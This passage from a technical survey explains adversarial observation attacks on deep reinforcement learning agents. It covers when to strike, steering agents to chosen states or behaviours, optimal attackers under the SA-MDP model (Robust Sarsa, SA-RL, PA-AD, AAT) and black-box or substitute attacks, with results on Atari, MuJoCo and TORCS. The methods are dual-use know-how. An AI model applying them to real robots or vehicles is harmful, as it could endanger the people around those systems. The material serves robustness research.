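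Li and colleagues note that some attackers follow the opposite rule to avoid detection, and strike only when the Q-values of the available actions vary little. A small perturbation is then more likely to change the action. The new action is nearly as good as the old one, so it probably looks less suspicious, but each strike also does little harm. Such an attacker would need many strikes, or would have to rely on small errors adding up.

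### Predicting the damage

Sun and colleagues object that the strategically-timed attack considers only the current step. Their critical point attack estimates what a strike would lead to several steps later:

1. Before the attack, the attacker trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Sun and colleagues used about 20 million frames recorded while the agent was training.
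2. At each step, the attacker uses this network and the agent's policy to predict the state M steps ahead if nobody interferes.
3. The attacker repeats the prediction for each possible sequence of N forced actions, after which the agent acts normally again.
4. If the most harmful sequence changes the predicted outcome by more than a threshold, the attacker carries it out. Otherwise the attacker waits for the next step and starts again.

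To compare outcomes, the attacker needs a measure of danger, T, and strikes when

|T(s′_(t+M)) − T(s_(t+M))| > Δ

where s′ is the predicted state after the attack and s is the predicted state without it. In TORCS, T is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attacker considered 200 steering angles for a single forced action and looked three steps ahead. At step 64 of one drive, for example, the prediction showed that one wrong steering angle would put the car in serious danger by step 67. The method identified critical moments with an accuracy of 81.5%.

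For Pong and Breakout, T combines the distance between paddle and ball with the probability that the ball is about to get past the paddle. Sun and colleagues needed at least two forced actions in a row to make the agent miss. They also predicted the contents of the console's memory, which include the positions of the ball and paddle, because screen images do not give those positions directly.

### Learning when to strike

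Designing a good measure of danger requires knowledge of the task. The second method from Sun and colleagues, the antagonist attack, uses reinforcement learning instead. It trains a second agent, the antagonist, which receives the true state and outputs a number that determines whether to strike, along with the action to force on the victim if it does. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, and the number of times it can strike in an episode is capped.

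Training the antagonist to estimate whether waiting or striking is better in each state avoids searching through all the possible timings. However, its policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot become more selective when it has one strike left. Adding the number of remaining strikes to its input would let it do so.

The table shows how many strikes each attack needed. The strategically-timed attack has no entries for the MuJoCo robots because it works only on agents that choose from a list of separate actions.

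| Task | Critical point | Antagonist | Strategically timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | – | about 80 |
| Hopper | – | 1 | – |
| Inverted Pendulum | – | 2 | – |
| Walker2d | – | 3 | – |
| HalfCheetah | – | 5 | – |

The antagonist's Atari counts are per life, so they are not directly comparable with the six frames per episode that Qu and colleagues reported for Breakout. The strategically-timed attack had to strike at 9.0% of steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, well below the 25% average that Lin and colleagues had found. In TORCS, where Sun and colleagues ran the comparison on an agent limited to seven fixed steering angles, the strategically-timed attack had to strike at 20% of steps.

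Sun and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method for each strike and assumed that it could always force the chosen action. Their results therefore show how few wrong actions it takes to ruin an episode. An attacker limited to a small, fixed epsilon might need more strikes or be unable to force some of those actions. When Li and colleagues trained their own attacker for Pong, it scored 0.98 with PGD perturbations but only 0.15 with the much fainter Carlini–Wagner ones.

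That attacker is a DQN agent with two actions, strike and wait. A separate method computes the perturbation. The attacker's reward is the score described above, so training pushes it both to lower the victim's return and to strike rarely. When PGD computed the perturbations, it scored higher than the strategically-timed attack in all five games. The largest difference was in Ms. Pac-Man, where it scored 0.82 against 0.65. The comparison favours the learned attacker, since it was the only one trained on the score.

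Li and colleagues also list three attacks on Pong that show how little the number of strikes can matter. Striking at 56% of the steps left the agent with a return of −9.38, and striking at 15% left it with −8.69. Striking at only 4% did the most damage, leaving it with −11.44.

The timing an attacker learns in one game doesn't transfer well to others. The attacker trained on Pong scored between 0.47 and 0.64 in the other four games. The attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.81 there but 0.04 in Pong.

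### Recent tests of sparse attacks

*ARB4WM*, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tested fixed schedules on Dreamer-type agents, which combine each image with a memory of earlier ones. The table gives the standard Dreamer agent's robustness scores (maximum 1) on four control tasks under random noise and under the attack on the world model's predictions.

| Frames attacked | Attack on the model's predictions | Random noise |
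|---|---|---|
| All | 0.585 | 0.911 |
| First half of the episode | 0.748 | 0.917 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.802 | 0.942 |
| Every second frame | 0.803 | 0.921 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.963 | 0.966 |

Attacking every fourth frame did less damage than adding random noise to every frame. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean images help the agent correct its memory if they arrive often enough. Kos and Song similarly found that perturbing every tenth frame of Pong has little effect. Both tests used fixed schedules, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who chooses when to strike based on what is happening.

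Of the three schedules that attack the same number of frames, the one that attacks the first half of the episode did the most damage. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that stay in the agent's memory after the attack stops. But an agent without memory could show the same pattern. For example, a walking robot that falls early has to get up before it can earn much reward, even if its later observations are accurate. Testing agents with and without memory on the same schedules would show how much of the effect comes from memory.

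An attack can also concentrate on certain inputs instead of certain moments. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe a four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal without touching hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all its inputs, the robot strayed slightly but still reached the goal. When they used the same perturbation budget mainly on inputs about what lay in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

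The STAR attack multiplies each input's perturbation by a weight, which is β for inputs the attacker judges critical and 1 − β for the rest. With β = 0.9, a critical input can change by up to 0.9 times epsilon and any other by up to 0.1 times epsilon. Concentrating the perturbation helps most when all inputs share one budget, as under the l_2 norm. Under l_infinity, leaving one input unchanged doesn't let the others change more, although it may make the attack harder to notice.

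Earlier attacks that took future rewards into account still produced perturbations with little connection from one step to the next. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to make perturbations that are more strongly correlated over time. The paper reports that this attack matched or outperformed the main existing ones on Atari games, simulated control tasks and a football game.

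### Steering the agent to a chosen state

The second attack from Lin and colleagues, the enchanting attack, tries to bring the agent to a particular state within H steps. The attacker first trains a network to predict future video frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions. This network needs no information about the victim. The attack then repeats the following steps:

1. The attacker samples 2,000 random sequences of H actions and predicts the final frame for each.
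2. The attacker ranks the sequences by how close the predicted frame is to the target and keeps the best 400.
3. The attacker samples new sequences that resemble those 400. If 300 of them start with "left", then about 75% of the new sequences do too. This procedure, the cross-entropy method, runs for five rounds.
4. The attacker takes the best sequence and computes a perturbation that makes the agent choose its first action.
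5. The agent acts, the game moves on, and the attacker plans again from the new state.

Replanning at every step matters because errors accumulate. If the attacker could force each action with 99% reliability, a plan of 40 actions would go entirely as intended only 67% of the time. If the attacker replans at each step, a failure only changes the starting point of the next plan.

To choose targets, Lin and colleagues let the agent play for a while, saved the game, took H random actions and recorded the resulting state. They then restored the saved game and tried to steer the agent to that state. For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predicted frames were less accurate.

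These targets were chosen to be reachable, and most were probably harmless. An attacker who wants a specific disaster may find that no sequence of actions leads to it from the current state. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often an agent would have ended up close to the target without an attack. This could happen often, because most of the screen stays the same over a few steps whatever the agent does.

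An attacker who can change an agent's actions doesn't need to falsify its observations. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), the researchers trained attackers to lead an agent to a different goal by altering its actions. Attackers that saw only the agent's actions learned better than those that also saw its state, and the researchers concluded that the extra information acted as noise.

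### Steering the agent towards a behaviour

Many harmful outcomes are hard to describe as a single target image. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. An attacker who minimises the robot's return drives it away from the coins, but an attacker who wants to cause damage would rather drive it into a bomb. Earlier attacks could aim for a chosen state or make the victim imitate a chosen policy, but the attacker needed that state or policy in advance. RAT learns the target behaviour from comparisons between pairs of short clips.

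The first part of RAT is a reward model, a network that gives a score to every combination of state and action. If R_A and R_B are the total scores of two clips, the model's probability that a person prefers clip A is

exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

For totals of 3 and 2, this probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards to train an "intention policy", which performs the desired behaviour when it controls the robot directly.

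The adversary is a third network. It outputs a perturbation δ within an l_infinity budget, and its training minimises the average of

h(s) · KL( π(· | s + δ) ‖ π_int(· | s) )

where π is the victim's policy and π_int is the intention policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The adversary therefore learns to produce false observations that make the victim act as the intention policy would act in the true state. The weight h(s) tells the adversary which states matter most, and a separate procedure adjusts the weights according to how well the resulting adversary performs. Unlike the enchanting attack, RAT does no planning during an episode, because the adversary has already learned what to output.

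Bai and colleagues tested RAT on simulated robot arms from Meta-World, a standard set of manipulation tasks. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the arm bring an object to within 5 centimetres of a wrong location. In the other, it had to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window that the arm had learned to open. They compared RAT with two rival learned attackers that normally minimise the victim's return, retraining both to pursue the target behaviour. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, using the better rival in each case. "True reward" means that the rivals were trained on the exact reward for the target behaviour instead of one learned from comparisons.

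| Scenario and task | RAT | Best rival, learned reward | Best rival, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location: Door Lock | 87.0 | 39.5 | 76.5 |
| Wrong location: Window Close | 72.5 | 23.5 | 99.0 |
| Wrong location: Drawer Close | 76.0 | 4.0 | 57.5 |
| Wrong location: Faucet Close | 91.0 | 4.5 | 66.5 |
| Opposite: Door Lock | 99.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Opposite: Window Close | 99.0 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
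| Opposite: Drawer Close | 92.0 | 79.0 | 88.5 |
| Opposite: Faucet Close | 96.0 | 32.0 | 19.0 |

Random perturbations succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. RAT did better than every competing method that learned from comparisons. A method that used the true reward outperformed RAT only in Window Close, where RAT's results varied widely. RAT's lead in the opposite version of Drawer Close was small compared with the variation between runs.

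The intention policy contributed most to these results. In a separate test on four tasks, removing it cut success rates from 81–99% to 0–22%. Bai and colleagues explain that a victim under a weak attack rarely gets close to the desired behaviour, so an adversary that learns only from the victim's own experience gets few useful examples. The intention policy provides more of these examples. Removing the weights h(s) lowered success by 8 to 11 percentage points on the two wrong-location tasks. On the two opposite tasks, it raised success by 5 points in one and lowered it by 1 point in the other.

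The comparisons came from a program that always gave the correct answer, so the results do not show how well RAT would work with people, who make mistakes and disagree with each other.

Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, policies trained on recorded experience to predict the next action in a sequence. Under attack, a simulated cheetah ran backwards and did a kind of push-up, while a two-legged walker balanced on one foot and appeared to dance. The paper shows images of these behaviours but gives no success rates.

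The enchanting attack and RAT both perturb the observation at every step while they steer the agent. Whether fewer strikes would be enough depends on the outcome the attacker wants. The critical point attack in TORCS also aimed for a specific outcome, getting the car off the road, and one forced action was enough because the car could not recover in time. Making a walker dance takes continued control because the walker returns to its normal gait once its observations are accurate again.

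## What is the worst that a bounded attacker can do?

An attack that lowers an agent's return doesn't show how far a better attacker with the same budget could lower it. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the worst case for a given budget is well defined and gave an equation for it. Nobody can solve the equation exactly for a game like Pong, but attackers that learn approximate solutions do far more damage than most of the attacks described so far.

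### An equation for the strongest attacker

The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such step;
- a discount factor γ.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) adds a sixth part, B. For each true state s, B(s) is the set of states that the attacker may show the agent, such as the l_infinity box around s.

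Suppose the victim's policy π is fixed. Let Ṽ(s) be the return it can expect from state s against the strongest attacker. Then

Ṽ(s) = min_(ŝ in B(s)) Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

The term in square brackets is the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The sum over s′ averages this over chance events in the environment, and the sum over a averages it over the victim's possible actions. The attacker chooses the allowed observation ŝ that gives the lowest average. The policy receives the false state ŝ, but the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the true state s.

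Ṽ appears on both sides because the attacker will attack again at the next step. The critic attack described earlier ignores this, since its Q-values estimate the victim's return if it acts undisturbed afterwards. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an attacker can force one of two mistakes on a walking robot. The first loses the robot 3 points and has no later effect. The second loses it 1 point but leaves it leaning, and another forced mistake would then lose it 50. The critic attack chooses the first, because an undisturbed robot would recover from the lean. The strongest attacker chooses the second because it can then force another mistake while the robot is leaning. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks that don't plan ahead "myopic".

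For a small task, a computer can solve the equation by repeatedly updating a guess. It starts with a value for every state, such as zero, computes the right-hand side for each state, and uses the results as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 passes are enough to reduce it a hundredfold. But each pass must go through every state and every allowed observation, which is impossible when the observation is an image.

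This worst case is an average over episodes, so an unlucky episode can be worse. Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker can reduce the return, based on how far the policy's action probabilities can shift within the attacker's budget. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) later corrected a constant in that limit.

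### Why the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning

For the attacker, the victim is just another part of the environment. The attacker sends in a false observation, the victim responds with an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The attacker's task is therefore itself an MDP:

| | Agent's task | Attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| State | True state s | True state s |
| Choice | An action | A false observation ŝ from B(s) |
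| What follows | The environment responds | The victim acts on ŝ, then the environment responds |
| Reward | r | −r |

The probability of reaching s′ after the attacker shows ŝ is

Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

This combines the victim's policy with the environment's probabilities. To keep the attacker within its budget, Zhang and colleagues in their proof penalize every observation outside B(s) heavily enough that the best attacker never uses one.

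If the victim's policy is fixed and has no memory, standard results about MDPs apply to the attacker. Under mild conditions, an optimal attacker exists, and it needs neither randomness nor memory because the best false observation depends only on the current true state.

The agent's problem is harder than the attacker's. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that only the attacker knows the true state. Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that even against a fixed attacker, the agent's best policy may need to use past observations and actions, because the information it acts on is unreliable.

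### A game with three states

A small example in the 2020 paper shows how an attacker changes what counts as a good policy. The game has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on takes the agent from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, and S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 point whenever it moves on from S1 or stays in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, earning 1 point at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

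Without an attack, the optimal policy moves on from S1 and stays in the other two states. It earns a point at every step, so its value is 100 from any starting state.

Suppose the attacker may show any state in place of any other. When the agent is in S1, the attacker shows S2, and the agent stays and earns nothing. When it is in S2 or S3, the attacker shows S1, and the agent moves on and earns nothing. The policy that was optimal now has a value of 0 from every state.

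An agent that chooses its actions by coin toss earns half a point per step on average, which gives it a value of 50 from any state. The attacker can't affect this, because the agent ignores what it sees. The table gives the value of several policies under the strongest attack.

| Policy | Starting in S1 | Starting in S2 | Starting in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
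| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues don't list the last policy, but the same arithmetic gives its values.

By the first theorem, a randomised policy can have an advantage that no deterministic policy matches. With two actions in each of three states, there are eight deterministic policies. Six of them use both actions and earn nothing, because the attacker can always trigger the wrong action. The other two are "always stay", which earns less than the coin toss from S1, and "always move on", which earns less from every state. So no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from every state, although in an ordinary MDP one always would. However, "always stay" earns twice as much as the coin toss from S2 and S3.

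According to the second theorem, there may be no policy that is best in every state. A policy is worth 100 from S2 and S3 only if it never leaves either. The attacker can make S2 look like any of the three states, so the agent must stay whatever it sees. It then also stays in S1, where it earns nothing, while choosing by coin toss would be worth 50 there. Any policy must therefore give up some value in one state to gain it in another.

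Both theorems concern policies without memory. An agent with memory that knows the game starts in S1 can ignore everything it sees, move on once, then stay forever and earn the full 100. Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring policies that depend on history.

The attacker in this game is also extremely strong, because the observations carry no information. The theorems show what can happen in some tasks, but not how often. They may not matter in a game like Pong, where input changes within the usual budget probably don't alter the best move.

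### Robust Sarsa: a better critic

Three attacks approximate the strongest attacker in tasks too large for a table. The earliest is Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It is a critic attack that doesn't rely on the critic left over from training.

The attacker runs the victim undisturbed and records each state s, action a and reward r, along with the next state s′ and action a′. A new network then learns the victim's Q-values from these records by minimising

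Σ [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max_(â near a) [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first sum makes each Q-value agree with the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the victim's next action, as in the standard Sarsa method. The second sum penalises the network if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly, for example by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight of this penalty is λ.

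The penalty matters because the attacker follows the gradient of Q. If the estimate drops sharply near some action but the true value does not, the gradient can lead the attacker to an action that only looks harmful. Robust Sarsa cut the undefended Hopper agent's return to 779, about half the return under MAD. On Humanoid, it cut the return to 1,036, only slightly lower than under MAD, and an attack that combined the two cut it to 884.

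Robust Sarsa is still myopic, so it can miss a sequence of small errors that leads to a large loss.

### SA-RL: learning the perturbation

The attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 applies reinforcement learning to the attacker's MDP directly. They called it the "optimal" attack, with quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the optimum. Later papers call it SA-RL. Training repeats these steps:

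1. The attacker's network reads the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ so that it stays within the budget.
3. The victim acts on the result, and the environment produces a reward r and a new state.
4. The program records the step with −r as the attacker's reward, and PPO uses the records to improve the attacker's network.

SA-RL never uses the victim's gradients. It only has to run the victim many times and observe the true states and rewards.

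The attacking network's weakness is the size of its output. It must choose a value for every number in the observation, which means 11 values in Hopper but 28,224 in Pong. Learning by trial and error is slow with that many choices, especially since most perturbations of an image don't change the victim's action.

### PA-AD: choosing the action first

Sun and colleagues (2021) reduced the search with an attack called Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), which searches over changes in the victim's behaviour instead of changes to its observations. A "director" network, trained by reinforcement learning, selects how the victim's behaviour should change. The "actor", a gradient search rather than a learned network, then looks for an observation within the budget that would cause that change.

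When the victim always takes its top-ranked action, as a DQN agent does, the director simply names an action â. The actor then looks for the observation s̃ in B(s) that maximises

π(â | s̃) − max_(a ≠ â) π(a | s̃)

The director names an action, and the victim takes it if it scores higher than every other action. In Pong, the director therefore chooses among six joystick actions, while SA-RL chooses changes to 28,224 pixels. For a robot, the director chooses target torques, and the actor brings the victim's torques as close to them as it can. In Ant, this means the director chooses eight torques instead of changes to 111 inputs.

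The antagonist attack in the previous section also learned which action to force, but its design assumed that every forced action would succeed. PA-AD's director learns from what the victim actually does. If the actor often fails to make the victim take a certain action, the director gets little reward for choosing that action and learns to choose another.

Sun and colleagues proved that a perfect director combined with a perfect actor is an optimal attacker. This is easiest to see for a victim that always takes its top-ranked action. If some allowed observation would make the victim take a certain action, that action's largest possible lead over the others is positive, and a perfect actor finds an observation that produces this lead. The director can therefore bring about every action that any other attacker could. Since the return depends only on the actions, choosing the action first does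 not weaken the attack.

When the victim samples its action from a probability distribution, the attacker can shift the probabilities by different amounts. The director chooses a direction, such as "less up, more down", and the actor shifts the probabilities as far that way as the budget allows. A smaller shift is never better for the attacker, because in the equation for the strongest attacker, the expected return is an average weighted by the action probabilities. If shifting these weights in some direction lowers the average, shifting them further lowers it more. Some optimal attacker therefore always makes the largest shift allowed, so the director only has to find the right direction in each state.

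These proofs assume that the sets of states and actions are finite and that the director and actor both work perfectly. In practice, the director may stop learning too early, and the actor's gradient search may miss an observation that would have worked. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs the victim's weights, which it uses in that search.

### From stopping a robot to reversing it

The table gives the average returns of undefended PPO agents over 50 episodes. Some of these agents differ from those in the earlier table of attacks.

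| Task | Budget | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The Robust Sarsa attack nearly stopped Ant and HalfCheetah and left each with less than a tenth of its normal return. Under SA-RL, both agents moved backwards and their returns became negative. Unlike an attacker that considers only the current step, one trained on whole episodes has reason to set up a long run in the wrong direction, because it is rewarded for every backward step.

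Hopper can't lose as much this way because its episode ends when it falls, so the attacker does best by making it fall early. PA-AD's result of 160 means the robot fell very soon after the start.

PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL in three of the four tasks. Its largest lead was in Ant, which has by far the most inputs, as expected if SA-RL is limited by the size of its search. SA-RL did better in HalfCheetah, but the difference was modest relative to the variation between episodes (standard deviations of 218 and 307). Two optimal attackers would do equal damage, so at least one method must have fallen short of the optimum in each task where the results clearly differ.

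The difference was much larger in Atari games. The next table shows results for attacks on DQN agents, with PA-AD and SA-RL trained for the same number of steps. "Best myopic attack" is the strongest of four attacks: FGSM, FGSM with momentum, an attack that pushes the agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value, and MAD.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Best myopic attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
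| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

In Pong, PA-AD made the agent lose every point with a budget about a twentieth of the usual 1/255. SA-RL had little effect on agents in most of the games, even though its formulation is also optimal in theory. After the same number of training steps as PA-AD, it was much weaker than simple gradient attacks, though it might have improved with more training. But planning ahead did not always matter. In Seaquest, PA-AD did no better than FGSM with momentum, and in Freeway its lead was small.

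How strong a learned attacker is also depends on its training settings, such as the learning rate. In another 2026 paper on adversarial importance sampling, Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent are often ineffective against another. They therefore trained 2,328 attackers for each agent, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

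### Linking perturbations across time steps

SA-RL and PA-AD choose each perturbation from the current state alone, which He and colleagues see as a weakness. Their Transformer-based attack is meant to correct it. Others had already tried to link perturbations across time steps, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) mentions a temporally coupled attack from 2024.

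The attack by He and colleagues, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), learns from recordings of earlier attacks. For each recorded perturbation δ, two networks estimate the advantage A, which measures how much more harm δ did than a typical perturbation in the same situation. Very large estimates are often errors, so the method compresses them:

Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

With λ = 1, for example, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, while 10 and 100 become 0.91 and 0.99. The Transformer then learns to reproduce the recorded perturbations, given their compressed advantages and the states, actions and perturbations that came before. It reads this history through three windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps. During an attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the Transformer produces a perturbation to match it.

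The table shows returns in Breakout when the attacker has the victim's weights. AdvRL-GAN and TSGE are two other learned attacks.

| Victim | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AdvRL-GAN | TSGE | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 355.8 | 34.3 | 46.4 | 32.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| A3C | 384.5 | 35.5 | 53.9 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 8.2 |
| TRPO | 415.6 | 34.6 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| PPO | 426.6 | 40.6 | 65.7 | 38.2 | 34.3 | 6.9 |

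AAT did the most damage to three of the four agents and almost tied with TSGE on the fourth. Against Pong agents with three kinds of defence, it was the strongest attack in 8 of 12 cases. The score of a DQN agent with adversarial training fell from 17.9 to −10.2 under AAT and to −4.7 under PA-AD. Across all their experiments, He and colleagues put AAT's improvement on existing learned attacks at about 3%, far less than its improvement on Breakout.

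In a simulated football game, gradient attacks such as FGSM often made the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass it to an opponent.

The links between time steps may not explain these results. Against a fixed victim without memory, an attacker that sees the full state gains nothing from remembering the past. History can help if the victim has a memory or if the attacker sees only part of the state, and it may also make a good attack easier to learn. He and colleagues varied the number of windows from one to five, but even with one window the attacker could see several past steps, so the test does not show how well an attacker without history would have done.

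PA-AD's conflicting results in Breakout are another reason for caution. It did less damage than plain FGSM in the study by He and colleagues, but Sun and colleagues had found the opposite, with a return of 44 under PA-AD and 86 under FGSM. The two studies used different victims and different norms (l_2 for He and colleagues, l_infinity for Sun and colleagues), and either may have trained PA-AD better than the other.

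AAT also depends heavily on its recordings, because it does not explore by trial and error as SA-RL and PA-AD do. When He and colleagues trained it on successful FGSM attacks, it reduced a DQN agent's return in Seaquest from 2,385 to 360, but only to 2,326 when they trained it on random perturbations that had done little harm.

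## How much must the attacker know, and how fast must it work?

PA-AD needs the victim's weights, while SA-RL needs many practice episodes with the victim. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) therefore lists PA-AD as white-box and SA-RL as black-box. The black-box label can mislead, because practising against somebody else's robot for thousands of episodes is a demanding requirement.

Other attackers need only the victim's outputs, a copy of the environment it trained in, or recordings of its behavior. All of them must still be able to alter an observation before it reaches the policy and before the next one arrives.

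### Reading only the victim's outputs

An attacker who can feed inputs to the policy and read the resulting Q-values or action probabilities can estimate the gradient. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used finite differences. The attacker raises one input slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

[L(s + h·e_i) − L(s − h·e_i)] / 2h

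where L is the attacker's loss, h is the size of the change, and e_i means that only input i changes. If the loss is 1.003 with a pixel raised by 0.01 and 0.999 with it lowered by 0.01, the estimated slope is 0.2. Each pixel takes two queries, so an image of 84 by 84 pixels takes 14,112.

To use fewer queries, Pan and colleagues also tried adaptive sampling, which starts with random pixels, keeps those with large gradients, tests their neighbours, and repeats. This works if the important pixels are close together, as they are in a ball or a road edge.

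The table gives the reward a DQN agent earned over the first 500 frames in the driving simulator TORCS. Without an attack, the agent earned 571. In the last row, the attacker cannot see the agent's weights or outputs but has trained a substitute agent.

| Attack | Queries per image | Reward, ε = 0.05 | Reward, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the victim's weights | – | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Finite differences, every pixel | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
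| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | about 3,500 | 43.2 | 18.9 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| FGSM on a substitute agent | – | 45.2 | 18.6 |

Estimating the gradient by finite differences did almost as much damage as using the real gradient. With the larger of the two perturbation budgets, adaptive sampling did nearly as much damage with less than a tenth of the queries. Both budgets are generous, allowing pixel changes of about 13 and 26 grey levels.

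The genetic search by Qu and colleagues, which changes only a few pixels, doesn't estimate a gradient. It scores each candidate perturbation by subtracting the probability of the action the agent originally preferred from the highest probability of any other action. The search stops when the score is positive, which means the agent's choice has changed, and it uses at most 400 queries per frame. In the game Qbert, changing two pixels cut a DQN agent's return from 10,000 to 0. Starting from the perturbation that had worked on the previous attacked frame sped up the search, and sometimes that perturbation worked again without further search.

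Both methods need the numbers the agent uses to choose an action. Pan and colleagues have in mind a company that ships a runnable copy of its agent or offers it as an online service, which could give an attacker access to those numbers. An attacker who can only watch a robot move can't see them.

### Training a substitute

An attacker with a copy of the training environment can train a substitute agent, compute perturbations on it, and apply them to the victim's inputs. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of this attack on their Atari agents. In one, the attacker knew the victim's training method, settings and network design, but not its random starting weights. In the other, the attacker didn't know the training method or settings either, and used a substitute trained by a different method.

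Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim. Perturbations computed from the victim's own network lowered the return most, followed by those from a network trained by the same method, then those from a network trained by a different method. But in most games, even perturbations from a network trained by a different method reduced the return significantly, especially with larger budgets. Under the l_1 norm, they were nearly as effective in most cases as perturbations computed with the victim's weights, probably because l_1 perturbations can create features such as a fake ball, which would mislead any agent that plays Pong.

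Pan and colleagues' results for other tasks show that an attack can lose little effectiveness when it uses a substitute. The attacker knew the training method, and the budget was 0.005.

| Task | No attack | FGSM with the victim's weights | FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | −14 | −14 |
| Enduro | 43 | 2 | 5 |
| Hopper | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 |

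In HalfCheetah, perturbations computed from the substitute did more harm than those computed from the exact gradient, though the two attacks were nearly equal with a budget of 0.01. The substitute can do better because FGSM only approximates the best perturbation for a single step, so having the exact gradient does not guarantee the lowest return.

### Watching the agent

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered unlimited access to the victim's environment unrealistic. Their attacker can only eavesdrop, and trains a stand-in for the victim on whatever signals it intercepts:

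- From observations alone, a "psychic" network learns to predict the next frame.
- From observations and rewards, an "assessor" learns to predict the discounted return from each state.
- From observations and actions, an "imitator" learns to predict what the victim will do.

The attacker then runs FGSM on the stand-in. The psychic and the assessor don't choose actions, but Inkawhich and colleagues expected networks trained on related tasks to rely on similar image features. For example, a network that predicts the next frame of Pong has to track the ball and paddles.

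They trained each stand-in for 2.5 million steps on recorded play and tested it against DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games. They used victims that had trained with small random noise, because such noise alone had disrupted ordinary agents. The imitator did about as much damage as a full substitute agent in every game. The assessor generally needed a larger budget to match it, and the psychic was usually weaker still. But in Breakout, where the next frame follows predictably from the current one, the psychic roughly matched the others.

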